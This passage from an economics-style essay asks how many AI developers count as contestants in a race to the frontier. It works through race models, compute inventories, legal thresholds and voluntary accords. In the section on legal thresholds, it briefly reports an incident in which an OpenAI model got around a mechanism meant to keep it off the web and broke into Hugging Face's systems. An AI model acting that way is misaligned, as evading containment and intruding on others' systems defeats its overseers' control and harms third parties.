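nr + κ(n − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. Suppose a lab arrives one month earlier. It gains r from getting its money sooner and κ(n − 1)π/n from better odds, but it counts only one nth of the hazard that its speed adds, so multiplying the gain by n gives the hurdle. With three labs, r at 0.25% and κ at 0.075, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for leadership. The hurdle would be 0.25% for any number of labs if one rule set the pace for all of them, or if every lab published all its findings immediately.

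| Labs | Hurdle, per month | Computing power in capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The research share jumps because the value of a month rises slowly as labs speed up. That value is 5.0% when labs use 11% of their computing power for research and only 8.3% when they use 50%, so a modest increase in the hurdle raises the research share a lot. With four labs, the share reaches its ceiling of 95%, since safety takes the other 5%, and a fifth lab cannot raise it further. In this scenario, going from the three labs that Gan counts to the six companies that signed the White House accord changes the research share only because it adds a fourth lab.

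Gan says these figures are outputs of a scenario, not estimates of the risk from any real lab. The row for three labs is mostly an input, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example, assumed the 50% research share, and then chose κ so that three racing labs would pick that share. Only the other rows are results of the model, and they depend on the scenario. For example, if takeoff at the reference speed lasts 12 months instead of 18 and κ stays the same, three labs already race at the 95% ceiling, and a fourth could not make them race any faster.

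Gan's treatment of hazard matters even more for the count. In the table, each of n labs carries one nth of the industry's hazard, so labs working at a given pace create the same total danger whether there are two or five. Adding a lab therefore makes each existing lab's research less dangerous, which helps isolate the effect of competition but is an odd description of the world. Gan also tries giving every lab a fixed amount of hazard, and the hurdle then barely changes as labs are added. By Gan's formula it is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so five labs race no harder than two.

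In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, total risk still rises with the number of labs, but now because there are more places where something can go wrong. If every lab stayed at 50% research, arithmetic on Gan's hazard figures would give a catastrophe probability of 60% for two labs, 84% for four and 90% for five. The model's actual results are somewhat lower, because the labs slow down a little when the hurdle falls. The two versions call for different remedies. A rule on pace removes most of the danger if it comes from labs racing harder, but if each lab adds danger of its own, more labs mean more risk even when they all keep to a slow pace.

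How rivals respond when one lab voluntarily slows down also depends on the number of labs, n. Near the point where all labs behave alike, rivals slow down too if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times the value each lab keeps whoever wins, and they speed up if it is less. Gan sets the prize at three times that value. With two labs, the rival would therefore slow down too; with three, rivals would not react to a small change; with four, they would speed up if they were not already at the ceiling. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda expect competitors to follow a firm that commits convincingly to caution, whereas in Gan's model this depends on the number of labs.

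### What does a new entrant bring?

Using any of these models requires deciding whether a new developer brings its own resources or takes them from the others. Gan gives every lab its own computing power, so four labs have a third more in total than three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give four firms the same total as three. Both situations can occur in one industry. If chipmakers are already selling everything they can produce, a start-up that rents a large cluster takes it from someone else, and researchers who leave one lab to found another bring no new people into the race. A developer does add to the total if its rivals could never have bought its chips, or if its government pays for new factories. Counting each of these developers as one more contestant hides the difference. The existing labs gain a rival either way, but they keep all their computing power in Gan's model, while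 a fixed total also takes away part of what they could have spent on safety.

Anyone counting labs must also decide whether a new entrant adds a hazard of its own. Suppose five labs each run a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%. If a single unknown fact about the technology decides the outcome for every lab, as in Polborn's model, the chance is 10%, and a sixth lab that is no more reckless than the rest adds nothing. A theft or a botched test inside one company looks like an independent risk. A flaw in a training method all the labs use looks more like the shared unknown in Polborn's model. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an entrant is dangerous only if it wins, because nothing the losers build matters.

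Most real entrants fall somewhere in between, and the models do not show where. Gan states that the baseline "does not estimate how adding an actual frontier changes physical risk". The effect probably varies by developer. A company that trains with borrowed methods on rented chips may barely change the industry's resources or hazards, and affect the race only by changing how hard the others work to stay ahead of it.

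## What makes a developer a contestant?

In the contest models, a contestant is an actor whose own spending gives it some chance of winning and whose moves its rivals respond to. No public record shows either fact about a real company. People who count developers therefore use criteria that are easier to observe: what a company says it wants to build, how much computing power it has used, how well its models perform, or whether it is on some official list. Their counts can range from two developers to 72, depending on the criterion and threshold they choose.

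Some published counts have no stated criteria. Epoch AI's dataset of AI companies, which covers revenue, staff and spending, has no formal rules for selection. Its compilers started with companies near the frontier and the most commercially important ones, and they left out Alibaba because they had too little financial data. That omission does no harm in a dataset about revenue, but anyone who used the dataset to count contestants would miss one of China's leading developers.

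### Declared aim

The simplest test is whether a developer is trying to win. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) searched journals, conference proceedings, websites and news articles for every active project that aimed to build AGI, and found 45 in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

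Most of the projects on Baum's list had no realistic chance of building artificial general intelligence first. The list includes DeepMind and OpenAI, but also Cyc, whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a database by hand since the 1980s. One of the three largest projects was the Human Brain Project, a European academic programme that ended in 2023 without producing a rival to DeepMind or OpenAI. A second search usually turns up projects that the first one missed, so the rise from 45 to 72 projects does not show that the race became more crowded.

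The test can also leave out serious rivals, since it depends on how a company chooses to describe itself. Anthropic says its mission is to help the world through the transition to transformative AI, and a strict reader could decide that this is not a declared aim to build AGI. Surveys also go out of date. The 2020 survey predates Anthropic, founded in 2021, and xAI and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023.

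With 72 contestants, the lottery formula gives total spending equal to 99% of the prize's value, but this result is meaningless because the formula assumes that all 72 are equally matched. The long list is not a problem in Naudé and Dimitri's model, where a leader that wants the highest chance of winning keeps out dozens of hopeless candidates as easily as one.

### Training compute

A large training run takes chips and money that few organisations have, so it is harder to fake than a mission statement. Training compute also suits regulators as a measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a developer can estimate its compute before training starts and measure it before release, that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify the figure, and that a high threshold exempts small firms.

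Epoch AI keeps an inventory of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its researchers reviewed the releases of seven companies known to have enough chips, then searched leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for any other model that scored as well as the weakest model known to have used that much compute. They found 33 models from 12 developers, the newest from mid-2025. OpenAI has eight models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection have two each, and Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco have one each. Microsoft was among the seven companies reviewed but has no models on the list.

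For some of these models the calculation is simple. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is also Epoch AI's figure.

Many developers publish neither number. Epoch AI's researchers estimate the compute used for these developers' language models from test scores. For each test, they fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose compute is known. They then find the compute that each curve implies for the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed, and take the median across tests.

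To check the method, they applied it to models whose true compute they knew, leaving each one out of the curve-fitting in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. Five of the seven estimates were too high. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it in the inventory.

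Errors in this direction are expected, because a developer with better training methods gets a higher score from the same compute, and the curve then overestimates its compute. To limit the problem, the researchers fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and they did not estimate compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because it came out later than the other models. The method also affects the count. When a developer keeps its compute secret, the test largely measures how capable its model is, so compute and capability are less independent than they look.

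The number of developers also depends heavily on the cut-off. The table below applies higher cut-offs to the inventory, using only the models for which Epoch AI gives a figure. The last column shows what the lottery's outlay share would be if all the developers that pass the cut-off were equal.

| Training compute of at least | Developers | Who drops out | Outlay share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 12 | | 92% |
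| 2 × 10^25 | 8 | Nvidia, Huawei, Aramco, Inflection | 88% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 6 | Mistral, ByteDance | 83% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 5 | Zhipu | 80% |
| 10^26 | 2 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | 50% |

Raising the cut-off fivefold removes seven developers but lowers the outlay share by only 12 percentage points. In Gan's scenario it changes nothing. The last step, from five developers to two, matters far more in both models but is the least reliable. Epoch AI gives no figure for several of the strongest OpenAI and Google models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and any of them may have passed 10^26. It labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, "speculative".

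The list of 12 also includes two developers that are doubtful contestants. Inflection is on it because it trained two models at about 10^25 FLOP, but it stopped competing at the frontier after Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Models are never removed from an inventory, so a count based on one includes companies that have left the race. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is on the list for a model trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That model may well interest a regulator, but it seems very unlikely to make OpenAI train faster.

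DeepSeek is missing for the opposite reason. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V2 model used 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, and the company became famous in early 2025 for getting close to the leaders with modest computing power. Its rivals responded to it, which makes it a contestant under the definition above. The threshold is also hard to apply precisely, since the researchers found 22 more models that they believe fall below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out.

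### Fixed and moving thresholds

More developers cross a fixed compute threshold every year because chips get cheaper and budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030 (61 and 528).

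Most of the growth in such a count would come from developers doing what the leaders had done years before, so using it as n would exaggerate how quickly the race was getting more crowded. A moving threshold avoids this. Kumar and Manning also count the models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and forecast a steady 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI uses nearly the same rule, but counts only notable models, and expects 11 in 2030.

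These forecasts count AI models, but a contest model takes the number of developers as an input. If each developer near the top released two or three such AI models a year, 14 to 16 of them would mean five to eight developers. The factor-of-ten rule can also be applied to the inventory itself, where the largest run is xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The five developers above a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25, are xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Google passes with Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25, a margin much smaller than the usual estimation error, although its later models probably used more compute.

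Epoch AI uses another relative rule in its main database, where a frontier model is one that was in the top five by training compute when it came out. This works for tracking the frontier over time but not for measuring n, since there are five places however many developers are close behind, and one company can hold several of them. Rankings near the cut-off are also uncertain, because the database labels some compute estimates as accurate only within a factor of 30. A model recorded at 10^26 could have used anything from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

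### When the leader uses less compute

In December 2026, Anthropic gave a rare account of how much compute its models took to train. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

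The statement concerns models from 2026 and the inventory ends in 2025, so they don't directly contradict each other. But if Anthropic could advance the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26, the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for a model from May 2025 looks high, and the true count at that cut-off may be one instead of two. The statement also gives some reason to expect fewer models above 10^26 than forecast, because the forecasters assumed that developers would keep scaling their training runs.

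Reinforcement learning also weakens the test. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, OpenAI probably used less than a tenth as much compute on the reasoning training behind o1-high as on the initial training of GPT-4o, and still got a large gain in capability. Adding both stages into one total hides how much more the second achieved per operation, so developers with equal totals can differ widely in capability.

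Training compute still has a place in the models. In the lottery, it is the largest part of a contestant's spending that outsiders can estimate. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues depends on who holds chips, which an inventory of training runs shows only roughly. The long list of 12 suits models in which every developer adds its own hazard, such as Gan's second version, because an accident at a company far behind the leaders could still do harm, even if no rival was watching it.

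### Capability

Under a capability test, developers count as contestants if their models come within some distance of the best one, however much they spent. This test handles the awkward cases above better than a compute test does. Inflection stops counting as soon as its models fall behind, and a developer that does well with few chips counts. For example, the compute inventory includes Nvidia but not Moonshot, although Moonshot's model outscored Nvidia's.

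A developer's distance from the best score can be measured in points or in months, and the choice can change who counts as a contestant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two years before. A rule that admits every developer within 8 points of the best score would include those up to a year behind if that score rises by 8 points a year, but only those up to six months behind if it rises by 16.

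Scores are also uncertain. On that index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a rule that admitted developers within three points of the leader would depend partly on chance. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a new version of the index, built on a Bayesian statistical model, that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

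The larger problem is that outsiders can test only the models they have access to. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart two weeks earlier that also included an unreleased model.

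Suppose a lab finishes a model in August and releases it in December. A rival that finishes an equally good model in December and releases it immediately will look level with the lab, although it is four months behind. When a leading lab delays releases out of caution, the race therefore looks closer than it is, and a rule such as "within six months of the leader" counts too many developers as contestants. The error varies with each lab's release policy, so no fixed correction would remove it.

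Both companies' charts track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In principle, outsiders could use it to compare labs without waiting for releases. But Kaplan notes that labs rarely share this data, and that it does not reflect anything a model learns during reinforcement learning. A count based on pretraining loss would currently include only these two companies.

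Of the four tests, capability comes closest to fitting the all-pay auction and the model by Armstrong and colleagues, since the highest score wins in both. When labs keep their best models private, the race becomes more like the version of that model in which each team knows only its own capability. Rivals may still know more than the public does, for instance through staff who change jobs.

How many months a developer can trail the leader and still count as a contestant also depends on the model of the race. The more decisive a small lead is in the model, the fewer months the rule should allow. In Gan's model, labs use their AI systems for research long before customers see them, so a count based on that model should compare unreleased systems.

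### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers have had to decide which developers their rules cover, and their criteria look like ready-made ways to count contestants. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, the 12 developers in the inventory had crossed the threshold by mid-2025, although the Act covers only those that offer their models in the EU.

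California's SB 53, from 2025, applies above 10^26 FLOP of training compute and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold and, with the amendments agreed at signing, a similar revenue test. Among developers with a published compute estimate in mid-2025, the threshold would have covered only xAI and, less certainly, Anthropic. The revenue test excludes small companies, including some that could be serious contestants because investors are paying for their training runs.

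Anthropic thinks 10^26 is too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had supported the Californian figure as a starting point, but had been recommending 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish added that the lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Part of the reason for the change, according to McCandlish, was that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems after getting around a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

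These laws are about danger, and a company can be dangerous without being a rival. Their lists are therefore a better guide to how many places something could go wrong than to how many firms push each other to go faster.

### Voluntary lists

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish how they would handle severe risks from their models. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also Samsung, IBM and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the time. The list mixes frontier companies with large companies that use AI.

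The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, plus xAI, which has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. The rest of the code applies to any provider of a general-purpose model, which is why the signatories include Fastweb, an Italian telecommunications company. Of the 12 developers in the compute inventory, only Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code.

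Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta refused to sign the code. Meta remains subject to the AI Act but must show compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny. Its absence reflects its relations with Brussels, and counting only signatories as contestants would leave out one of the largest spenders in the race.

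The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced on 29 September 2026, has the shortest list: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The accord asks developers for internal controls on their models, a dedicated team to run those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to oversee the work. It sets no penalties or timeline.

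The list of six names depended a good deal on which executives were talking to each other. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought of the accord after a conversation at a state dinner, spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch at which the executives agreed to it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

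Signatures matter for a different quantity in the models, the number of contestants that have not signed. In Gan's model, labs slow down if one rule binds them all, so an agreement that leaves out a serious contestant doesn't slow them. Finding the number of non-signers requires a count of contestants that does not come from the agreement itself.

### Which developers pass

The table below compares the compute inventory with the voluntary lists. It omits declared aim because the latest survey predates several of the developers, and capability because the answer depends on how many months are allowed.

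| Developer | 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 | Within a tenth of the largest run, mid-2025 | Seoul, first signatories | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI | yes | yes | yes | safety chapter | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mistral | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
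| Nvidia | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Zhipu | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Inflection | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| ByteDance | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Huawei | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Aramco | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Microsoft | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Amazon | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Alibaba | no | no | no | no | no |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Total on the full list** | **12** | **5** | **16** | **21, plus xAI in part** | **6** |

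OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI appear in every column, and Meta is missing only from the list it refused to join. Five is therefore a fairly safe minimum for the number of firms, as long as each counts as a separate contestant.

Alibaba and DeepSeek have "no" in every column, although Epoch AI's definition of a frontier developer covers the leading Chinese labs. Counting both would raise n from five to seven and the lottery's outlay share from 80% to 86%. It would change nothing in Gan's scenario, but it could matter a lot in Polborn's model, because one of the two may be the developer that most wants to win.

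## How should unequal contestants be added up?

Adding Alibaba and DeepSeek to the five largest American developers raises the lottery's outlay share from 80% to 86%, but only if all seven are equally strong, and they are not. Even among the American five, OpenAI had nearly three times as much computing power as xAI at the end of 2025, yet a head count gives both the same weight. The lottery model also works for unequal contestants and yields a number that can replace n in the formula for total spending.

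### The effective number of contestants

Suppose contestant i buys x_i lottery tickets at a cost of c_i each. For an AI developer, a ticket might be a unit of computing power, which some developers get more cheaply than others. Every contestant values the prize at V. If the contestants together buy X tickets, i's chance of winning is p_i = x_i/X.

One more ticket raises that chance by (1 − p_i)/X. The contestant buys until the gain equals the cost:

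V(1 − p_i)/X = c_i.

Multiplying both sides by x_i, and writing p_i for x_i/X, gives the contestant's spending:

c_i x_i = V p_i(1 − p_i).

Since the chances add up to 1, total spending divided by V is

1 − Σp_i².

With n equal contestants, Σp_i² is 1/n and the formula reduces to the earlier one. An unequal field therefore has the same outlay share as 1/Σp_i² equal contestants, so 1/Σp_i² is its effective number of contestants. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares, with market shares in place of chances, to measure how concentrated an industry is.

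If five contestants have winning chances of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%, the squares of those chances add up to 0.285. The effective number of contestants is therefore 3.5 and the outlay share is 71.5%, against 80% for five equal contestants. The favourite spends 24% of the prize and the weakest contestant less than 5%. The favourite's expected profit is 40% minus 24%, or 16% of the prize, which is the square of its chance of winning. The same holds for the others, so Σp_i² is the share of the prize that the contestants together expect to keep.

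The correction can be much larger when there are only two contestants. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) gives the outlay share of a pair whose dollars buy a_1 and a_2 tickets as 2a_1a_2/(a_1 + a_2)². If one gets four times as many tickets per dollar as the other, together they spend 32% of the prize, compared with 50% for equal contestants, and the effective number of contestants is 1.5.

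### Who takes part at all

Some contestants do best by spending nothing. The condition above is equivalent to p_i = 1 − c_i X/V, which falls to zero when c_i reaches V/X. A contestant with a higher cost would lose money on its first ticket.

Adding up this equation over m active contestants, whose costs sum to C, gives X = V(m − 1)/C. A newcomer therefore enters only if its cost is below C/(m − 1). If three contestants have costs of 1, 1 and 1.2, their chances of winning are 37.5, 37.5 and 25%, and a fourth enters only if its cost is below 3.2/2 = 1.6. A fourth with a cost of 1.5 wins only 4% of the time. Its entry raises the head count from three to four, but the effective number only from 2.9 to 3.1.

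*Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) solved the lottery for any number of contestants who differ in ability or in how much they value the prize. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives a closed-form solution in which entry depends only on each contestant's ratio of cost to valuation. A developer that pays twice as much for chips as its rival but values winning twice as much is therefore equally likely to win. As above, the weakest of three players stays out if its ratio exceeds the sum of the other two ratios.

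The limit falls as the number of rivals grows. A newcomer's cost has to be below 2 against two rivals with a cost of 1, and below 1.25 against five such rivals. Cornes and Hartley prove that when there are enough contestants of the most efficient type, nobody else spends anything. The remaining contestants are then equal, so a head count of them is correct again.

### Computing power at the five largest developers

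Nobody publishes the winning chances of AI developers. If those chances are proportional to computing power, each developer's share of computing power can stand in for its chance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the following estimates of the computing power each developer used, on owned or rented chips. The estimates are in Nvidia H100 equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

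| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | 26% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | 19% |
| Meta | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | 16% |
| xAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) | 10% |
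| **Effective number** | **4.6 (3.0–5.0)** | **4.5 (3.6–4.9)** | |
| **Outlay share** | **78% (67–80%)** | **78% (72–80%)** | |

The last two rows are calculated from the medians. Their ranges run from the lowest to the highest result possible if every developer is within its own interval. The likely range is narrower, because all five estimates would have to be wrong in a particular combination to reach either end. For the end of 2023, Epoch AI has a figure only for OpenAI, about 103,000, so there is no effective number for that year. When Epoch AI launched the dataset, it gave a slightly lower figure for xAI, 615,000, which also gives an effective number of 4.5.

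The estimates vary a lot in quality. OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its data centres had, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales. The main source for Anthropic's 2025 figure is a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to separate the AI lab's chips from the rest of the company's. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind used about 46% of Google's working chips and Meta's lab about half of Meta's, and calls the second guess "vibe-sy". The xAI figure is the most reliable because SpaceX, its owner, has published chip counts.

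Epoch AI has not yet estimated computing power for the end of 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power would grow about fourfold over the year and the world's stock of AI chips about threefold. If the other three developers' computing power grew as fast as the world's stock, the effective number would fall to 4.3.

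The 2025 shares imply surprisingly small differences in cost under the formula. Each contestant's cost is proportional to 1 − p_i, so xAI's costs would be only 25% higher than OpenAI's, although xAI has about a third of OpenAI's computing power. A sixth developer would stay out if its costs were more than 40% above OpenAI's.

Actual prices don't fit this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind, which mostly uses Google's own chips, pays less than half of what cloud customers pay for comparable Nvidia chips. In the lottery, a contestant with half the costs of four equal rivals would have 56% of the tickets, but DeepMind has about 26%. One explanation is that Google could rent the same chips to outsiders, so it gives up the market price by using them itself. Or DeepMind may be spending less than the lottery predicts, in which case the 78% is too high.

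### What leaving out Chinese developers does

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these come from chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. The estimate covers every use of AI chips in China, and ChinaTalk does not divide it among developers.

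A rough calculation can still show how much the omission matters. Epoch AI counts six leading AI firms in China. Suppose that they share some part of the 2.8 million equally:

| Part of China's computing power used by the six firms | Effective number, all 11 developers | Outlay share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 78% |
| A quarter | 5.6 | 82% |
| Half | 6.6 | 85% |
| All | 8.3 | 88% |

Even the most generous assumption gives 8.3 contestants, not 11. An unequal split among the six Chinese firms would lower the results. If one firm had half of the national total and the others nothing, the effective number would be 5.5. Leaving the Chinese firms out probably still distorts the effective number more than any error in the American figures, since the effective number for the five American developers alone can't exceed five.

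The same goes for American companies that Epoch AI does not cover. It does not know how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon use for their own frontier models. A sixth American developer the size of xAI would raise the effective number from 4.5 to 5.3, while one with 100,000 H100 equivalents would raise it only to 4.7. Small developers therefore need less careful counting than large ones.

Only contestants belong in the total, however. Epoch AI thinks that the five developers used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Dividing by the world total would make each developer's share much smaller and the race look far more crowded than it is.

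### Computing power, research, revenue or users?

Developers use some of their chips to serve customers, which does not directly improve the next AI model. The relevant figure for Gan's model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is computing power for research. OpenAI used about 900,000 H100 equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025, roughly half its total. Epoch AI's evidence weakly suggests about a million for DeepMind. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 went to research and training.

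If Anthropic's research share was 60%, and Meta and xAI used between half and all of their chips for research, the effective number is between 4.4 and 4.9. This is close to the 4.5 for all chips, so the lack of better data on research matters little here.

Using money instead of chips makes more difference. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and OpenAI $16.3 billion, a ratio of 42%, but the ratio of their computing power at the end of the year was 68%. Anthropic may have bought cheaper chips, or added most of them late in the year. In the lottery, a contestant's chance depends on its tickets, so shares of computing power are the better input. Even if the model were right, shares of spending would overstate the effective number of contestants, because a weaker contestant pays more per ticket. In the five-contestant example above, they give 4.0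 instead of 3.5.

Revenue gives a much shorter list. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. The effective number for these two alone is 1.9. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models on cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its cut. Reducing Anthropic's figure by a quarter to allow for this gives 2.0. Adding the six Chinese firms, which together earn about a tenth as much as the two leaders, gives about 2.3.

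Revenue shows who has been winning customers. It is a poor guide to who could win the next round because it leaves out Google and Meta, which can pay for AI out of advertising. It also indicates where computing power is heading, since both leaders spend much of their income on chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

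The number of users is a poor measure of strength. OpenAI serves about a billion people, but on average they pay much less than businesses do, and by the summer of 2026 the company was earning less than Anthropic. Free users also take up chips that could be used for research.

### Where the formula fails

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that doubling a developer's computing power doubles its odds against each rival. Cornes and Hartley also analyse Tullock's general contest with a power r below 1, where effort has diminishing returns. For n equal contestants, the outlay share is r(1 − 1/n), and the same algebra gives r(1 − Σp_i²) for unequal ones. Nobody drops out when r is below 1, because the first dollar is always worth spending.

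When the power r is 0.5, the five American developers' chances are closer together than their computing power, and the effective number is 4.9. But the outlay share is only 40%, half of what the effective number alone would suggest. When r is 2, a lead in computing power produces a larger lead in chances, and the effective number falls to 3.7. The same spending on chips can therefore mean different numbers of contestants, depending on how much chips matter.

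In an all-pay auction, where the highest effort wins for certain, the effective number is no use. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) cites proofs by Siegel that only two players take part when there is one prize and the players' costs can be ranked. Suppose the strongest player has a cost of 1 and the next a cost of 1.25. The second can't profitably spend more than V, which buys it V/1.25 units of effort. The first can match that for 0.8V and win for sure, so it expects a profit of 0.2V, and the second expects nothing. Since one of them collects V and their expected profits total 0.2V, their combined spending must average 0.8V. In general, the outlay share is the leader's cost divided by the runner-up's.

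A third developer, however large, changes nothing unless it overtakes the runner-up, so the figure to look for is the gap between the top two. The result is weaker when one player's effort also affects the others, as it does when labs learn from each other's work. In that case, *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* proves only that, under certain conditions, an equilibrium exists in which two players take part, and there may be other equilibria.

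The effective number is also an unreliable measure of danger, because it comes from a formula for spending. A head count is right for risks like those in the earlier example, where five labs each pose an independent 10% risk of catastrophe. Counting them as only 3.5 labs because their chances of winning are unequal would lower the estimated chance of a catastrophe from 41% to 31%, although the two weakest labs would be no less dangerous.

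### Being ahead and being behind

Developers may also behave differently when leading than when trailing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with people recruited online, who played companies racing in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the group.

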